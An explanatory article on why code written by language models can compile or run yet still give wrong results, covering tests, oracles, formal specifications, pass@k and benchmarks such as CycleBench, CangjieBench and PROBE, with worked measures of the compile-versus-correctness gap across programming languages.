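# Code that runs and code that does what was intended: the gap in programs written by language models

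## Compiling, running and doing what was intended

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write computer programs from a description in ordinary language. For example, a developer asks for the second-largest number in a list, and the model returns a function, which is a named piece of code that takes an input and gives back a result. Sometimes the function does not run, and the developer sees an error message. At other times it runs to the end but returns the wrong number, with no error message to reveal the mistake.

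A machine can check in seconds whether a program crashes on a given input, but checking whether its output is correct requires a source of correct answers, and nobody has a complete one for most new programs. Compiling, running and doing what was intended are worth separating because each needs its own evidence.

| The program... | Evidence | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| parses | The text follows the grammar of the programming language | The parser, the part of a compiler or interpreter that reads the code |
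| compiles | Names, types and references fit together, and the build finishes | The compiler |
| finishes without crashing | A completed run on particular inputs | The machine that runs it |
| passes the given tests | Right outputs on chosen inputs | Whoever chose the inputs and the expected outputs |
| meets its specification | Right outputs on every permitted input | A proof, or a test of every possible case |
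| does what the user wanted | The user's own judgement | The user |

*Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (Du, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a similar hierarchy of language model errors, in which compilers catch the shallow errors and the deeper ones require analysis of how a program behaves.

### From text to a running program

Suppose the specification, the statement of what the program must do, reads as follows: given a list of whole numbers, return the second-largest distinct value, or nothing if the list has fewer than two distinct values. A model might answer with this function in Python, a widely used programming language:

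```python
def second_largest(values):
    ordered = sorted(values)
    if len(ordered) < 2:
        return None
    return ordered[-2]
```

The function sorts the numbers from smallest to largest. If there are fewer than two, it returns `None`, Python's marker for "nothing". Otherwise it returns the second-to-last number.

Without the closing bracket after `sorted(values`, the text would not parse and no line of it would run. With the bracket in place, a program in many languages must still get through the compiler, which translates the whole program into a form the machine can execute and rejects it if the parts do not fit together. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, sorted 146 compilation failures by their first error message, using programs for industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. Malformed statements and declarations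 made up 53% of the messages, incompatible types 14% and invalid references to variables another 14%. A program free of all these faults can still compute the wrong thing.

How many errors a compiler can catch depends on how the language handles types, which are kinds of value such as numbers, text or lists. In a statically typed language, such as Java or Rust, the compiler works out the types before the program runs and rejects mismatches. Python is dynamically typed, so it checks types only as each operation executes, and it usually runs code through an interpreter without a separate build step. A Java version of `second_largest` that expects a list of numbers would not compile if another part of the program passed it the word "hello", whereas the Python version sorts the five letters and returns "l". If the model had misspelt `sorted`, Python would still load the file and fail only when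 it ran that line. "It compiles" is therefore a stronger claim about a Rust program than about a Python one. The claim is still limited, since a static type checker would accept the function above, which has the right types: it takes a list of numbers and returns a number or nothing.

If the model had left out the check on the list's length, the function would still return 5 for [3, 9, 5] but would crash on [7], because a one-item list has no second-to-last item. A run without errors is evidence only about the inputs used in that run. The version with the check is also wrong, even though it finishes on any list of whole numbers.

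### Tests and oracles

A unit test calls one small part of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Three reasonable tests for this function would be [3, 9, 5], which should give 5; [4, 1, 8, 6], which should give 6; and [7], which should give nothing. The function passes all three but fails on [9, 9, 5]. The sorted list is 5, 9, 9, so the function returns the second-to-last item, 9, instead of the second-largest distinct value, 5. Adding `set`, as in `sorted(set(values))`, fixes this by removing duplicates before sorting.

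*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, a survey by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), uses "hallucination" for almost any kind of bad code, not only for invented facts. It sorts faulty output into syntactic, runtime execution, functional correctness and code quality hallucinations. Code like the unrepaired version is a functional correctness hallucination, a program that executes but does not satisfy its requirements. Some of these programs have an incorrect logical flow, such as a missing corner case or a wrong condition. Others depart from an explicit request, which the survey calls requirement deviation. The two can be hard to separate, because a tie for first place is a corner case, but the request did contain the word "distinct". Code quality hallucinations, such as security holes and wasted memory, fall outside the table above because a program can have them and still give right answers.

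Software engineers call the source of a test's expected result the oracle. For the three tests above, the oracle was a person doing the sums. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for comparing models) store expected values with each task. Others run a trusted reference program on the same inputs and count its outputs as correct. CycleBench, which Chen and colleagues built for controller programs, works this way. In *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) had two people independently write a reference database query for each question. Experts stepped in when the two queries gave different results.

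Oracles can be wrong too. Lee and colleagues note errors in some solutions labelled correct in HumanEval, a well-known benchmark. Researchers usually have to trust the oracle. For example, in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) define correctness as adherence to the specification, check it by running tests, and openly assume that the reference solutions are right.

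Even with a perfect oracle, a finite set of tests leaves most inputs untried. A pass means that no tested input triggered a bug (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026, *Verified but Vacuous*). The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued decades earlier that testing can reveal bugs but can never "show their absence". The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists exceptions that Dijkstra allowed. If there are few possible inputs, a tester can try them all. If the inputs fall into classes, and someone can prove that a right answer for one member of a class guarantees right answers for the rest, one test per class is enough.

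When `second_largest` is given a list of three numbers, only their order and any ties between them matter, which leaves thirteen patterns. The faulty function is right on the six patterns without ties and on the three in which the two smaller numbers tie, such as [5, 5, 9]. It fails on the other four, in which the largest value repeats. A careful tester could therefore include a list with repeated values, see every test pass and still miss the mistake.

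Tests are still useful. The test [3, 9, 5] excludes any function that returns the largest or the smallest value, and each further test excludes more wrong programs. Passing is evidence of behavioural correctness, and the strength of that evidence depends on which inputs the tests include.

### Specifications and wishes

A proof can cover the inputs that tests leave out. In formal verification, someone writes the specification in a mathematical language, and a program called a verifier checks a proof that the code meets it on every permitted input. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real software issues. The model Claude Opus 4.8 wrote fixes that passed every hidden test (a test the model cannot see), but about a quarter of these had counterexamples, permitted inputs for which the code violates the specification.

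A verifier checks a program only against its formal specification, so a weak specification can let a wrong program pass. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a result of zero or more. A function that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies it, and the verifier accepts the proof. When they reproduced an earlier system, the verifier accepted 99.1% of its programs for HumanEval tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal statement of what the result should be. Their own system requires such a statement, yet 11.48% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.82% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are the most obvious possible explanation, but a faulty test or an error in translating the verified code to the final language could cause the same failure.

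The last level cannot be proved. Ma and colleagues accept that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches what somebody meant by an informal request. Suppose the person who asked for `second_largest` is a teacher who wants the mark of the second-best pupil. Two pupils have 9 and one has 5. The specification mistakenly asks for the second-largest "distinct" value, so the repaired function returns 5, although the second-best pupil has a 9. The unrepaired function violates the specification but would have returned 9, the answer the teacher wanted.

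### From comparing text to running tests

Researchers once scored generated code mainly by how closely it resembled a reference solution, often using BLEU, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues argued for running unit tests instead, as some work on code translation had done in 2019 and 2020. They released HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) describes both HumanEval and MBPP, a set of 974 short tasks that also comes with tests.

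Textual similarity to a correct program is a poor test of whether code is right. In `second_largest`, the right and wrong versions differ by a single word, while a correct version that uses a loop instead of sorting would share little text with either. On HumanEval problems, the BLEU scores of right and wrong programs overlapped heavily. A model's own probabilities are also an unreliable guide. Ribeiro and colleagues show two functions meant to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and CodeLlama 7B gave the higher probability to the wrong one, which looks in the odd positions.

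The usual score on such benchmarks is pass@1, the probability that a single generated program passes all the tests for its task. To estimate it, researchers generate n programs for a task, count the c that pass, and average c/n over all tasks. The general form, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k programs passes:

pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 3 programs out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 but pass@5 is about 0.92. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can pick out a correct program from the five, which again requires an oracle.

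Pass@1 gives a program credit only if it passes every test. A program that passes two tests out of three gets the same score as one with a missing bracket. Pass@1 alone therefore cannot show whether a model's failed programs crash or run without errors but give wrong answers. A study must also report how many programs compiled or ran to show this.

Tests are still the standard in 2026. Vempaty and colleagues compute pass@1 with the 2021 formula, and coding agents, which carry out programming tasks in many steps, are usually evaluated with hidden test suites. Scores have risen, however. The best model in the 2021 HumanEval paper solved 37.7% of the problems with one program per problem, while frontier models now solve 70–95% of similar problems. Text comparison is still used mainly where no tests exist, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024).

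### Names that mislead

Some metrics with "execution" in their names measure much more than whether a program runs. To count towards CycleBench's "execution pass rate", for example, a controller program must match the reference program's outputs after every scan, the repeated cycle in which it reads its inputs and updates its outputs.

Research on database queries also uses a name that can mislead. The model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the main score is "execution accuracy", which Li and colleagues define as the share of queries whose results are identical to those of the reference query. GPT-4 scored 54.89% in 2023, against 92.96% for people. Queries that run but return different results count as failures, so GPT-4's score doesn't mean that nearly half of its queries crashed.

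*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (Martín-Abellán and Kröll, 2026) reports both how often a model's queries run and how often they return the expected results. A large open model was given 49 questions about electricity meters, five times each. On average, 98.8% of its queries ran without error, but only 54.7% returned the expected results when extra columns were ignored, and 36.7% when the columns had to be the same and in the same order. The paper calls the first figure the "Executable SQL Rate", and *Feather-SQL* (2025) calls much the same measure "Execution Proportion".

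Execution accuracy has the same weakness as any finite test, since it checks a query on only one database. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) points out that a query without a required filter for salaries above 50,000 still matches if everyone in the test data earns more than that. The measure can also reject a good query because of the order of its columns. In one configuration that Martín-Abellán and Kröll tested, pairs of experts agreed to accept 9 of 24 queries that had run but failed even the lenient comparison.

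The terms below keep the two kinds of correctness apart, whatever name a study uses.

| Term | Meaning | Names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Execution correctness | The compiler or interpreter accepts the program, and it finishes on the given inputs without crashing | Executable SQL Rate, Execution Proportion |
| Compile rate | Share of all tasks for which the generated program builds | Compilation rate |
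| Behavioural correctness | The program does what its specification or user intended; in practice, tests or a reference program decide | Functional correctness |
| Behavioural pass rate | Share of all tasks for which the program also passes every behavioural check | pass@1, execution pass rate, execution accuracy |
| Behavioural failure | The program runs to completion and gives a wrong result | Functional correctness hallucination |

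Many studies measure execution correctness only by compile rate, although a program that compiles can still crash. The gap is the compile rate minus the behavioural pass rate, in percentage points.

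## How the gap is measured

Many benchmarks publish only pass@1, which is not enough to work out the gap. *ParEval-Repo* (2025), a benchmark in which models translate whole programs for high-performance computing, adds build@k. It uses the pass@k formula but counts programs that build instead of programs that are correct. Build@1 is therefore the compile rate, and build@1 minus pass@1 is the gap.

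Chen and colleagues presented CycleBench, a benchmark of controller programs, in October 2026. It includes both rates for every model tested and checks outputs unusually closely, so it is a good example for working through the measures.

### How CycleBench checks a program

A factory controller repeats a scan many times a second, in which it might read a button and switch a motor on or off. The program can store values between scans, so the right output may depend on the whole history of inputs.

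The benchmark has 301 tasks in Structured Text, a standard programming language for these controllers. To build it, Chen and colleagues collected 591 existing programs. They dropped 12 that did not run properly in their test environment and another 274 while removing near-duplicates and selecting by hand. Two controller engineers reviewed the remaining 305 and rejected four. The remaining programs are mostly small, with a median of 29 lines, two inputs and two outputs. Each is the reference program for one task. Language models helped write the task descriptions and choose the test inputs, but the expected outputs come only from running the reference programs.

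A model under test receives the description, the names and types of the inputs and outputs, their starting values, and any constants such as the length of a delay. It doesn't receive the reference program or the test inputs. The test inputs form 684 scenarios, each a list of input values for successive scans, with 61,424 scans in total. The evaluation software builds the model's program and the reference program and starts both from the same values. For each scan, it gives both programs the same inputs, advances a simulated clock by a fixed step, runs each program once, and compares every output. The model fails the task if any output differs in any scan.

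One of GPT-4o's programs shows why the comparison happens after every scan. The task was a shift register, a row of four bits that moves along by one place on a signal while a new bit enters at the front. GPT-4o's program updated the bits from front to back, overwriting each old bit before copying it, so the new bit filled the whole row. When the row held 1111 and a 0 entered, the output should have been 0111 but was 0000. Two scans later a reset cleared the rows in both programs, and they agreed from then on, so a check of only the final outputs would have missed the error.

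The comparison is so strict that a program can fail because of a rounding difference. As with any finite set of tests, passing shows only that the program gave the expected results in the scenarios supplied.

### The pooled result

Chen and colleagues tested eight models with four ways of generating a program. Single-attempt generation prompts the model once and uses whatever it returns. The other three methods adapt published systems (Agents4PLC, LLM4PLC and AutoPLC) that add steps such as planning or looking up examples, then use compiler messages to repair the code. Over 301 tasks, this gives 9,632 outcomes. The program compiled in 8,090 of them (83.99%) and also matched the reference throughout in 6,942 (72.07%). The gap is 11.92 percentage points, or 1,148 programs that compiled but did not match the reference throughout. A missing or unusable answer counts as a failure to compile, so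 every task stays in the denominator.

Some of those 1,148 programs might have crashed instead of giving wrong outputs. Chen and colleagues sorted the failures by stage for five of the eight models. Of 6,020 outcomes, 0.03% (about two programs) were crashes or loading failures after compilation, and 12.39% (about 746 programs) ran to the end but gave wrong outputs. Wrong outputs therefore account for almost the whole gap in these five models. The results for the other three do not separate crashes from wrong outputs.

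The 95% interval for the pooled gap runs from 9.63 to 14.43 points. Chen and colleagues computed it by bootstrapping. They drew 301 tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats and including all of each drawn task's outcomes, then recalculated the gap. They did this 20,000 times, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this grouping is necessary. Scores on related questions tend to rise and fall together, so treating them as independent makes the average seem more precise than it is. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the standard error tripled once Miller allowed for the grouping. In CycleBench each task contributes 32 outcomes, and when one model fails a task, others often fail it too. If all 9,632 outcomes were independent, the interval would run from about 11.3 to 12.6 points. The actual interval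 is nearly four times as wide, about what 700 independent outcomes would give. It accounts for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, but not for chance in the generation itself, because each model returned only one program per task and method.

### Three measures from two rates

Let C be the compile rate and B the behavioural pass rate, both as shares of all tasks. Three measures follow:

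gap = C − B

conditional failure rate = (C − B) / C

behavioural share of failures = (C − B) / (1 − B)

All three measures have the same numerator, the number of programs that compile and then fail. The gap divides it by the number of tasks, the conditional failure rate by the number of programs that compile, and the behavioural share by the total number of failures. The results can differ greatly, as two of the CycleBench models show. The figures below are for single-attempt generation, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

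| | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that compile, of 301 | 291 | 208 |
| Programs that also pass | 254 | 176 |
| Programs that compile and then fail | 37 | 32 |
| Tasks with no compiled program | 10 | 93 |
| C | 96.68% | 69.10% |
| B | 84.39% | 58.47% |
| Gap | 12.29 points | 10.63 points |
| Conditional failure rate | 12.7% | 15.4% |
| Behavioural share of failures | 78.7% | 25.6% |

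The gaps for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next differ by less than two points. GPT-5.5 produced 37 programs that compiled and then failed, and Qwen3-Coder-Next produced 32. The compiler caught 10 failures from GPT-5.5 and 93 from Qwen3-Coder-Next. About 79% of GPT-5.5's failures therefore got past the compiler, compared with about 26% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's. GPT-5.5's share is higher mainly because it made so few mistakes that the compiler could catch, so the difference in shares doesn't show that it is more prone to silent mistakes.

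Each measure suits a different purpose. A developer whose program has just compiled can use the conditional failure rate to estimate the chance that it is wrong. The behavioural share is more useful to someone deciding where to spend effort. Perfect compiler feedback could remove at most 10 of GPT-5.5's 47 failures and 93 of Qwen3-Coder-Next's 125. The gap is the number of wrong programs per hundred requests that a compile check would let through.

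### Why a better model can have a wider gap

Let q be the share of compiled programs that pass. Then

B = C × q

and the gap is C × (1 − q). For GPT-5.5, q is 254/291, or 0.873. For Qwen3-Coder-Next it is 176/208, or 0.846.

The second formula shows that the gap depends both on how often programs compile and on how often those that compile behave correctly. If q stays at 0.85 while the compile rate rises from 40% to 100%, the behavioural pass rate rises from 34% to 85%, but the gap widens from 6 points to 15. The gap widens whenever C rises by more points than B. This happened with CycleGen, a method that Chen and colleagues built to improve on single attempts. It raised the behavioural pass rate by 8.68 points, but the compile rate rose by more, so the gap widened from 10.30 points to 11.59.

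The gap also can't exceed the compile rate C, so a model whose programs almost never compile must have a small gap. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran controller programs in a simulated factory, where a program succeeds if, for instance, the gripper delivers the workpiece. Instead of a compile rate, they report how often programs pass a check of their syntax, structure and connections. GPT-4o's programs passed this check in 15.4% of cases and completed the task without a safety violation in 1.9%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98.2% and 61.5%. Judged by the gap alone, GPT-4o would look better, with a gap of 13.5 points against about 37 for GPT-5.5.

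The conditional failure rate avoids this problem, since it is 87.7% for GPT-4o and 37.3% for GPT-5.5. Kim and colleagues call this measure the "Execution Gap", which is easy to confuse with C − B, and report it alongside separate rates of task success and safety violations. They warn that a lower value need not mean better results overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a lower conditional failure rate than GPT-5.5, at 30.7%, but passes the initial check in only 82.5% of cases. Multiplying that pass rate by the 69.3% of passing cases that do not then fail gives a clean success rate of 57.2%, against 61.5% for GPT-5.5.

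The four generation methods in CycleBench show the same problem. Each row pools all eight models.

| Method | C | B | Gap (points) | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 84.93% | 74.63% | 10.30 | 12.1% |
| Agents4PLC, adapted | 88.21% | 76.33% | 11.88 | 13.5% |
| LLM4PLC, adapted | 90.53% | 74.42% | 16.11 | 17.8% |
| AutoPLC, adapted | 72.30% | 62.92% | 9.39 | 13.0% |

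The adapted AutoPLC has the narrowest gap but by far the lowest behavioural pass rate (B). The adapted LLM4PLC has the highest compile rate but also the widest gap, so its B is level with that of single attempts. Both adapted versions leave out parts of the original systems. B is the right measure for ranking models or methods. The gap and the conditional failure rate can help explain a ranking, but they can't replace B.

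### Splitting the difference between two models

GPT-5.5's behavioural pass rate, B, is 25.9 points higher than Qwen3-Coder-Next's. B is the compile rate multiplied by q, the share of compiled programs that behave correctly, so part of the difference comes from each factor. Changing one factor at a time separates the two parts, but their sizes depend on which factor changes first. Raising Qwen3-Coder-Next's compile rate to GPT-5.5's first attributes 23.3 points to compiling and 2.6 to behaviour. Raising q first attributes 24.1 points to compiling and 1.8 to behaviour.

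Logarithms remove this dependence because they turn a product into a sum:

ln(B₁/B₂) = ln(C₁/C₂) + ln(q₁/q₂)

With GPT-5.5 as model 1 and Qwen3-Coder-Next as model 2, this gives

0.367 = 0.336 + 0.031

GPT-5.5 writes 40% more programs that compile than Qwen3-Coder-Next does, but its compiled programs are only about 3% more likely to pass. Compiling therefore accounts for about 92% of the difference in pass rate between the two models, and the behaviour of compiled programs accounts for about 8%.

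Other comparisons come out the opposite way. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with AutoPLC on 65 tasks that required new code inside an existing controller project. Both systems used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AutoPLC's programs compiled more often, 95.4% against 89.2%, but their average score for matching a reference program's outputs was lower, 45.7 out of 100 against 57.4. Programs that do not compile score zero, so the same split works with the average score in place of B. The natural logarithm of the ratio of SemaPLC's average score to AutoPLC's is 0.228, the sum of −0.067 for compiling and +0.295 for behaviour.

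Whether a program compiles also depends on the compiler. CycleBench uses Matiec, an open-source compiler for controller languages. When Kim and colleagues ran Matiec on the 100 reference programs for their own benchmark, it rejected 31 of them, 19 for the notation used to convert one type of value to another and 12 for arithmetic that mixed types of number. All 31 compiled after changes to only those details. Some of a model's compilation failures may likewise come from writing in a slightly different dialect of the language. A more permissive compiler would raise C, and would also raise B if the newly accepted programs behaved correctly.

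### Which tasks the compiled programs come from

The conditional failure rate q is also hard to compare between models because it is averaged over different sets of tasks, 291 for GPT-5.5 and 208 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. The 93 tasks on which Qwen3-Coder-Next produced no compiled program are unlikely to be a random sample. If they are the harder ones, its q comes from an easier set of tasks.

An invented example shows how misleading this selection effect can be. A benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. A strong model writes programs that compile for all 100 tasks, and a weak model does so for all the easy tasks but only 10 of the hard ones.

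| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 57 of 60 compiled programs pass (95%) | 28 of 40 pass (70%) | 15 of 100 = 15.0% |
| Weak model | 54 of 60 compiled programs pass (90%) | 6 of 10 pass (60%) | 10 of 70 = 14.3% |

The weak model is worse on both easy and hard tasks. Its conditional failure rate is still lower because it has so few compiled programs for the hard tasks, where failures are common.

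The example assumes that programs fail to compile on the same tasks where compiled programs misbehave. This is broadly true in CycleBench, where programs for the longest tasks compile less often and fail more often once compiled. The selection effect there probably makes Qwen3-Coder-Next look better than it is, so the 8% attributed to behaviour using logarithms is more likely too low than too high.

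Selection can also distort a comparison of one model with itself. Tu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash first without any verification, and then with a review against the specification, compiler feedback and test runs. The share of output checks that failed because the program did not build or run fell from 33.4% to 3.3%, and the share with a missing output fell from 41.3% to 18.2%. Correct outputs rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, and wrong values rose from 2.1% to 24.4%. Among the checks that produced a value to compare, the proportion of wrong values rose from about 8% to 31%, which makes the system look worse even though its correct outputs more than doubled. As Tu and colleagues point out, a program that does not run has no outputs to judge, so more wrong values need not mean worse code. Many of the new errors may come from programs that previously would not have run.

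Comparing GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks requires results for individual tasks, because the published totals allow a wide range of outcomes. Qwen3-Coder-Next wrote programs that compiled for 208 tasks, and 85% of them passed. If GPT-5.5's programs compiled for all of those tasks as well as 83 others, it passed all 208 shared tasks if its 37 behavioural failures were all among the other 83, but only 171 (82%) if they were all among the shared tasks. On the shared tasks, GPT-5.5 could therefore be anything from slightly worse to 15 points better.

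Medical statisticians know this problem as truncation by death. *Causal Inference* (2017) describes a trial that measures how a treatment affects patients' quality of life, in which some patients die before the measurement. Quality of life is undefined for them, just as the outputs of a program that never compiled are undefined. A comparison of the survivors in each group can mislead, because a treatment that keeps the sickest patients alive will have sicker survivors. The remedy, which Donald Rubin proposed in 2006, is to compare only the patients who would survive under either treatment. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (2026) calls them "always-survivors" and writes the effect of the treatment on them as

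E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | S¹ = 1, S⁰ = 1]

Here Y¹ and Y⁰ are a patient's outcomes with and without the treatment, S¹ and S⁰ indicate whether the patient would survive in each case, and E is the average. For two language models, Y is whether the program passes, S is whether it compiles, and the average is over the tasks for which both models' programs compile. Task difficulty corresponds to the severity of the illness, since both affect S and Y.

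Two models can attempt the same task, so researchers can compare their programs task by task. *OCTAVE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for browser games written by AI agents. A language model reads each game's source code to judge first whether the game can run, and then whether it meets each of ten requirements. To compare two agents' working games, the study uses only the tasks on which both agents' games passed the first check, which leaves 121 to 152 of the 180 tasks for each pair. Miller shows that matching by task also reduces the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores when the models tend to do badly on the same questions.

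Matching discards the tasks that only one agent could handle, so an agent that delivers working games for the hardest requests gets no credit for them. OCTAVE's main scores therefore cover all 180 tasks, and a game that fails the first check scores zero on every requirement.

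## How the gap differs between programming languages

A programming language's rules affect when a mistake comes to light. Suppose another part of a program adds ten to the result of `second_largest`. For the list [7] the result is "nothing", which cannot be added to ten. A Python program with this mistake loads normally and crashes only when the function is given a list that short. In Rust, the function's type must state that the result may be missing, and the strict compiler rejects the program until the programmer has written code for that case. Neither the Rust compiler nor the Python interpreter detects the mistake with [9, 9, 5], for which the function returns 9.

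A stricter language should turn some crashes and wrong outputs into compilation errors. But compilers also reject programs for reasons that have little to do with what the programs would compute, such as a keyword borrowed from another language. Models make more of these mistakes in languages that are rare in their training data.

A compiler that rejects more programs lowers the compile rate and can narrow the gap, but its effect on other measures depends on which programs it rejects. If it rejected only programs that would have misbehaved anyway, the behavioural pass rate would stay the same and a larger share of the compiled programs would pass. If it rejected correct and incorrect programs at the same rate, the behavioural pass rate would fall in proportion to the compile rate, and the share of compiled programs that fail would not change.

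### Cangjie, a language with little public code

Huawei released Cangjie, a statically typed programming language, in 2024 for writing apps on its HarmonyOS operating system. Little Cangjie code is public, so *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it to test how models perform in a language they have had little training on.

Their benchmark, CangjieBench, has 248 tasks. The 164 smaller ones are the HumanEval problems, each of which requires a single function. The other 84 come from ClassEval, a set of Python tasks that each require a class, which bundles data with functions (called methods) that work on it. The team left out 16 ClassEval tasks that depend on Python libraries with no Cangjie equivalent. One author translated every description, solution and test by hand, and two others checked the work. They then confirmed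 that the reference solutions pass the tests and that deliberately broken ones fail. A class passes only if each method passes its own tests and the class also passes a test of the methods working together.

Six models, all now more than a year old, each wrote one program per task. Cheng and colleagues also ran every task with a Python solution supplied, but the results here are for tasks given as written descriptions. Given only a written description, five of the six models had behavioural pass rates below 5%, and Kimi-K2 reached 15.3%. No model's compile rate was more than 2.8 points higher than its pass rate. The gap was small because few programs compiled at all. Of 1,488 attempts, 87 compiled and 74 passed.

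About 84% of the unaided failures in Cangjie contained syntax from other languages, such as Python's `for i in range(n)` or an `if` condition without the parentheses that Cangjie requires. Another 12% misused library functions or called ones that do not exist. Mismatched types and attempts to change fixed values, which a strict compiler is supposed to catch, made up less than 3%. Researchers labelled 788 of the failures by hand, and two language models labelled the rest.

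Cheng and colleagues then added a grammar sheet to the prompt, covering 20 topics, from loops to reserved words, in 2,146 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Across the six models, the compile rate rose from 5.8% to 42.5% and the behavioural pass rate from 5.0% to 36.6%, so the gap widened from about 1 point to 6. The conditional failure rate barely changed, from 15% without the sheet (13 of 87 compiled programs) to 14% with it (89 of 633). The 15% figure is uncertain because more than half of the 87 programs came from Kimi-K2. Still, the pattern is what a barrier would produce, since many more programs reached the tests with the sheet and failed them about as often as before. Nearly all of these failures were wrong answers, not crashes.

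Searching the official documentation or public Cangjie code for relevant extracts and pasting them into the prompt worked less well. Foreign syntax still accounted for 57% to 61% of failures.

GPT-5 also worked as an agent, using a tool that let it read the documentation, run the compiler and revise its code. Its results depended heavily on the size of the task.

| Help given to GPT-5 | Functions: compile | Functions: pass | Gap | Classes: compile | Classes: pass | Gap |
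|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3% | 6.7% | 0.6 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.0 |
| Grammar sheet | 67.1% | 64.0% | 3.1 | 40.5% | 23.8% | 16.7 |
| Agent | 87.2% | 84.8% | 2.4 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 35.8 |

GPT-5's difficulty with single functions in Cangjie was almost entirely with the language itself. Only 4 of the 143 functions that compiled were wrong, compared with 30 of the 57 classes that compiled. With the same model, language and tool, the gap was therefore about 2 percentage points on functions and 36 on classes.

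Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models fail on Cangjie because of syntax, not reasoning. That explanation fits the results for functions well but fits those for classes less well, since more than half of GPT-5's classes were still wrong after the compiler accepted them. A class has several methods, and a mistake in any one of them fails the task. HumanEval is also an old and much-copied benchmark, so GPT-5 may have known its algorithms unusually well. Repeating the class tasks in Python would show how much of the 36-point gap comes from Cangjie itself.

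### Five established languages

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) compares Python, Java, C++, C and Rust, which models know better. It used 1,651 programming-contest problems, and six models wrote five programs per problem in each language. Each problem has three to ten tests. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash are commercial, and the other four are small open models. All six are far behind today's best.

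The published rates are shares of test runs. A program that passes six of nine tests counts as two-thirds right, while all the runs of a program that does not compile count as compilation failures. The share of right outputs is therefore a more lenient measure than a behavioural pass rate. The table below shows the averages across the six models. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

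| Language | Right output | Wrong output | Too slow | Crashed | Did not compile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 48% | 31% | 12% | 9% | 0% |
| Java | 47% | 33% | 8% | 6% | 7% |
| C++ | 46% | 32% | 8% | 2% | 12% |
| C | 43% | 35% | 6% | 4% | 12% |
| Rust | 39% | 22% | 7% | 9% | 23% |

Wrong output is the most common failure in every language except Rust, where compilation failures are slightly more common. Rust also has the fewest wrong outputs, which Nogueira and colleagues attribute to many of the Rust programs never reaching the tests. They suggest that Rust programs often fail to compile because models have seen less Rust in training and its rules leave little room for small inaccuracies. The weaker models' Rust programs failed to compile most often, with a failure rate of 42% for Qwen2.5 14B compared with 6% for GPT-4.1-mini.

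Compilation failures explain only part of the difference. Among programs that compiled, Rust still has the lowest share of wrong outputs, at 28%, compared with 31% for Python and 39% for C. But it also has the highest share of crashes, at 12%, compared with 2% for C++. Some of those crashes would probably have been wrong outputs in another language. When a calculation produces a number too large for its type, a Rust program can stop with an error, whereas a C++ program usually continues with a wrong value. Runtime checks, like the compiler, can therefore change which category a mistake is counted in.

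### What the compilers rejected

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, the same three researchers, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), looked more closely at the failures that come with an error message. They took the PROBE programs in the four compiled languages, added a seventh model and a second style of prompt, and collected 86,726 programs that had failed to compile or had crashed. A language model sorted the errors by cause. On a sample of compilation errors, its labels exactly matched those of human experts 84% to 91% of the time, depending on the programming language.

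Of the 52,669 compilation failures in the collection, 23,416 are in Rust, 12,304 in C, 9,953 in C++ and 6,996 in Java. The collection leaves out wrong outputs because explaining one requires a judgement about what the program was meant to do, so it can't be used to measure the gap. It also leaves out Python, where many of the same mistakes would show up as crashes instead of compilation failures.

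With the ordinary prompt, 57% of the C++ compilation errors in the collection were missing imports, where the program used a library feature without the line that makes it available. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, missing imports accounted for 532 of 571 errors. A program with a missing import may be otherwise correct, so rejecting it does not necessarily prevent a wrong output.

Java and Rust make many common library features available automatically, and missing imports account for only 8% of the Java errors and 21% of the Rust errors. Mismatched types are the largest group in both, at 43%. Some of these mismatches would have led to wrong behaviour, but others are only a matter of notation. One Java program, for example, applies the ordinary remainder operator to a `BigInteger`, Java's type for very large whole numbers, which needs a method call instead. Another 17% of the Rust errors broke the language's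 ownership and lifetime rules, which determine which part of a program may use a piece of data and for how long.

The crashes support the point about overflowing numbers. Of 75 Rust crashes that the experts labelled by hand, 29 were overflows, compared with 5 in a C++ sample of the same size.

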